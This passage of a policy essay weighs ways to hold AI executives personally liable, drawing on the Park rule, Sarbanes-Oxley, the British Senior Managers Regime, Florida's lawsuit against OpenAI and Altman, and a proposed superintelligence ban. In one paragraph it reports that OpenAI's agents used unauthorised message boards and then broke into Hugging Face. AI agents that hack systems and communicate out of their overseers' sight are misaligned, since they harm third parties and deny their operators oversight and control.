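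A first offence of this kind carries at most a year in prison, and prosecutors use the rule sparingly, mostly in cases about food and drugs. Two cases show how it works now:

- In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, part of the group that sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty over misleading claims about how addictive it was. They paid $34.5 million between them and got probation.
- Austin and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each received a three-month sentence, although the government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

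The Purdue case shows that convicting executives does not always stop a company from breaking the law. Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty again in 2020, to crimes committed in the decade after its executives were convicted in 2007. The Sackler family, which owned the company, was not among those convicted. But nobody knows how many food and drug executives have fixed problems such as dirty warehouses because they knew about the Park case.

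| | Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | Senior Managers Regime | Responsible officer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable? | Chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | Approved managers of financial firms | Any manager with power over the violation |
| What fault is necessary? | Signing a report known to be false | Not taking reasonable steps | Not preventing a violation the manager could have prevented |
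| Maximum penalty | 20 years and $5 million | Unlimited fine and a ban from the industry | One year for a first offence |
| Use so far | Rare against chief executives | Few fines | Rare |

These standards would give different results for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. Under a certificate system, a prosecutor would need a signed statement that the agents were under control and proof that the signatory knew otherwise. A British-style regulator would ask what the manager in charge of the test environment had done to detect such messages, which is much easier to investigate.

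The responsible officer rule looks harshest, but it might not apply, because managers can't be guilty of failing to prevent a crime if OpenAI committed none. Selling rat-infested food is an offence whatever anyone intended, but hacking normally requires intent.

### Proposals to hold AI executives liable

Tsetis, the supplement maker who argues for personal liability in AI, writes that the people in charge of supplement companies have long been personally responsible for what they sell. This presumably refers to the responsible officer rule, since American food and drug law also covers supplements. But Tsetis proposes a milder standard for AI. Under Park, an executive who knew nothing could be convicted, while an AI executive would face consequences only for serious misconduct, such as knowingly releasing a dangerous system. Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

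Khan thinks enforcers can act without a new law. Product liability law covers dangerous goods, tort law covers negligence and recklessness, and criminal law covers the worst corporate conduct. Executives can be personally liable under these laws. Several judges have let cases against AI companies proceed past the first stage. Khan wants state and federal authorities to hold executives accountable immediately for the attack on Hugging Face and similar breaches.

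Holding executives personally liable for what an AI system does is difficult, at least in criminal law. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out a possible loophole in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into a computer, so a company can argue that it didn't know its program would do so, and prosecutors can't charge the program. The commentary calls for a federal court to test the question now, and for Congress to amend the law if it proves inadequate.

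According to the same commentary, civil law has begun to adapt to AI. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

#### Florida's case against Sam Altman

Florida has gone furthest in trying to use existing law against an AI executive. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production.

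The complaint's most specific allegation about a decision concerns GPT-4o. OpenAI allegedly learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a model, moved its own launch to the day before, and cut months of testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint relies heavily on press reports and former employees for these allegations.

Florida is suing under laws that include its ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Any person or company that wilfully breaks that ban can owe up to $10,000 per violation, and "wilfully" includes cases where the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. That standard is closer to carelessness than to the knowledge Tsetis would require, so Florida's existing law could be easier to use against an executive than the reform Tsetis has in mind.

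The number of violations matters as much as the maximum. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations at up to $5,000 each and set a penalty of $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The judge later added a $567 million order to repair the harm. At Florida's maximum, the same count would produce this:

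$$75{,}000 \times \$10{,}000 = \$750\text{ million}$$

The complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so this sum would be less than 0.1% of the company's value. It would ruin almost any executive whom a court held jointly responsible for it.

That outcome is a long way off. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Altman, who lives in California, has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him. If that argument succeeds, the case will continue against the company alone.

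Later in September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and third-party approval, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). If the court granted the order, one state judge would set conditions for models that people use everywhere, under a consumer law that doesn't define a qualified third party.

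OpenAI has said it is committed to working with Florida on policies for the whole industry, not just one company, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. It is also defending separate lawsuits brought by survivors and victims' families after a shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argues a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it provided, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. An executive might make the same arguments.

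#### Prison in the superintelligence bill

The harshest proposal is Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bill's bans and pauses, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare these with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill itself is narrower. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, prison would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside authorised companies, who violate it recklessly.

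Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the executive was certain of breaking the law. That seems a fair standard for dangerous technology, but only if people can tell what the law forbids. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Its list of "precursor" traits includes substantially speeding up AI research, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*.

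METR has already estimated that AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out more generally that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has traits the bill would ban. Executives would need a clear list of tests and thresholds before a jury could reasonably send them to prison for crossing one. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, so its sponsors have a chance to add such a list.

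### Scapegoats, paperwork and talent

Critics of personal liability worry that it punishes the wrong person. Many people take part in a large company's release decision, and the most powerful are usually the best at leaving no record of their role. The Purdue and TSB cases partly support this. Purdue's owners escaped conviction, and at TSB the regulators fined the chief information officer, not the chief executive who had led the bank through the move.

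Naming people in advance is the best protection. A developer could have to tell the authorities which manager approves releases, which one controls the agents it runs internally, and which one must act on warnings from the safety team. A chief executive could still overrule these managers, but only on the record, and the duty should then fall on whoever made the decision. The superintelligence bill is worse on this point because, according to Teknófilo, staff without decision-making roles could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, though whistleblowers might be exempt. For a mid-career engineer, that would be a heavier penalty than most executives have received under the British regime.

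Executives also protect themselves with paperwork. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many had their subordinates sign certificates too, so that everyone in the chain could blame somebody lower down. Britain's plan to halve the burden of its regime suggests that the compliance costs are real. Some of the paperwork is useful, however, because investigators of a failed launch need a dated record of who approved what.

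The more serious danger is that executives will try not to learn about problems. If the law punishes only those who knew, a prudent manager may prefer not to receive written warnings, and the safety team may stop sending them. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but someone has to prove that it was deliberate. A duty to take reasonable steps works better here, because an executive who fails to ask has not taken them. Such a duty should encourage the behaviour Tsetis describes, in which leaders make sure that problems reach them early and are not played down on the way up.

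Talented people might also leave or refuse the top jobs. This is plausible under a rule like Park's, which could make even a careful manager of thousands of people a criminal, but much less plausible under a rule against lying to regulators. British banks still find chief executives, and Tsetis built a multi-billion-dollar company while personally liable, though one founder's success is weak evidence about others. It would be worse if cautious people left and reckless ones stayed. Legislators can reduce that risk by making reasonable care a complete defence.

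### Insurance, opaque models and harm that nobody can undo

Insurance could weaken a personal penalty. Companies usually buy insurance that covers legal fees and settlements for their directors and senior managers, and many American companies also promise to reimburse them. British financial regulators forbid a firm to pay a manager's fine or insure against it, and an AI law could do the same. Nobody can insure against a ban or a prison sentence. In the earlier example, if an insurer paid the executive's $20 million fine, the ban would still cost the executive $150 million, so the chance of punishment needed to deter the early release would rise only from about 12% to about 13%.

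Causation is a harder problem. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt* explains that a crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and that generative models complicate both because even their makers can't fully explain or predict what they do. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. To convict the developer's chief executive of causing the death, a prosecutor would have to show that the criminals could not easily have carried out the attack without the model, that better safeguards would have stopped them, and that the executive understood this.

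Sarbanes-Oxley mostly avoids the difficulty of proving that an executive caused harm. A prosecutor has to show that the executive signed a certificate knowing it was false, but not that the certificate caused an investor to lose money. An AI law could similarly require the chief executive to certify that the company has done the tests in its safety framework, reported all serious incidents and hidden no evidence from its auditors. A court could then decide whether the company ran those tests as an ordinary question of fact, without having to decide whether more training would have changed the model's behavior, which may be impossible to know.

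The strongest objection is that punishment comes too late, because no prison sentence can undo a pandemic. The economist Dean Baker argues in The National Memo's *If Tech Bro Sam Altman 'Drives Drunk,' Let Him Face Criminal Prosecution* that executives will take more care beforehand if they expect to go to prison. Baker compares them to drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for creating a risk. Baker sets extinction aside and considers disasters such as an AI that breaks into a city's traffic controls. Baker also distrusts the people who would run a federal AI regulator, and prefers to rely on state prosecutors and civil suits for that reason.

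The comparison with drunk driving works only in part. Police can stop a drunk driver before a crash because a breath test gives a number and the law sets a limit. No comparable test exists for a model that might help someone develop a pathogen. The law could still punish earlier conduct that is easy to identify, such as releasing a model without a required test, giving evaluators false records or defying a suspension order. Prosecutors could then act while the harm is still preventable.

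Even then, fear of punishment won't always deter executives. Tsetis notes that AI leaders stand to make billions from their decisions. If the chief executive in the earlier example owned 20% of the company instead of 2%, the early release would bring in $200 million, and a $170 million penalty would not be a deterrent even if punishment were certain. Someone who believes a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway may also see little reason to hold back. For the most serious risks, personal liability can support a power to block a model but can't replace it.

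### What an audit report can prove

An outside auditor's report can show what a manager knew and when, which is evidence these cases usually lack. Park's case is an early example of such evidence. The FDA had written to Park in 1970 about unsanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia, and inspectors later found similar conditions in Baltimore. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the earlier warning to show that Park could not simply rely on his staff to keep the warehouses clean.

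Suppose an assessor reports on 1 March that a model's biology safeguards fail against a simple trick. The chief executive receives the report that day and releases the model on 15 March with the fault still there. Under a knowledge standard, the report would be close to proof that the executive knew about the fault, unless they had a good reason to doubt it. Under a British-style standard, the dispute would be about what the executive did during those two weeks. The report would also give a good defence to a safety manager who had passed it upwards and asked for a delay.

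An inconclusive report can still be evidence against an executive. If the assessor had only four days and says it can't tell whether the model is dangerous, nobody can prove that the executive knew of a danger. But the executive did know that the question was open, which could support a charge of recklessness if the possible harm was large enough.

Companies can weaken this evidence. The White House accord sends audit findings to a committee of the board, so a chief executive could deny having read them, and there might be proof only that the directors knew. A company can also commission a review through its lawyers and claim that it is confidential legal advice. Any law that relies on audits as evidence should therefore require the auditor to send its report to the responsible manager by name, and the manager to sign a reply. The FRONTIER Act already gives a company 14 days to describe its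 response to a bad report, so Congress would need to add little more than a requirement that the manager sign the response. California's rule that auditors keep their reports for at least ten years would help in cases that take as long as TSB's did.

An executive can use a favourable audit report to show reasonable care, so a lenient auditor becomes more valuable as the executive's legal risk grows. Personal liability could therefore make audits worse if the executive who needs the defence also chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in Gujarat had a similar reason to prefer auditors who falsely passed them, and part of the remedy there was to assign auditors rather than let factories choose them.
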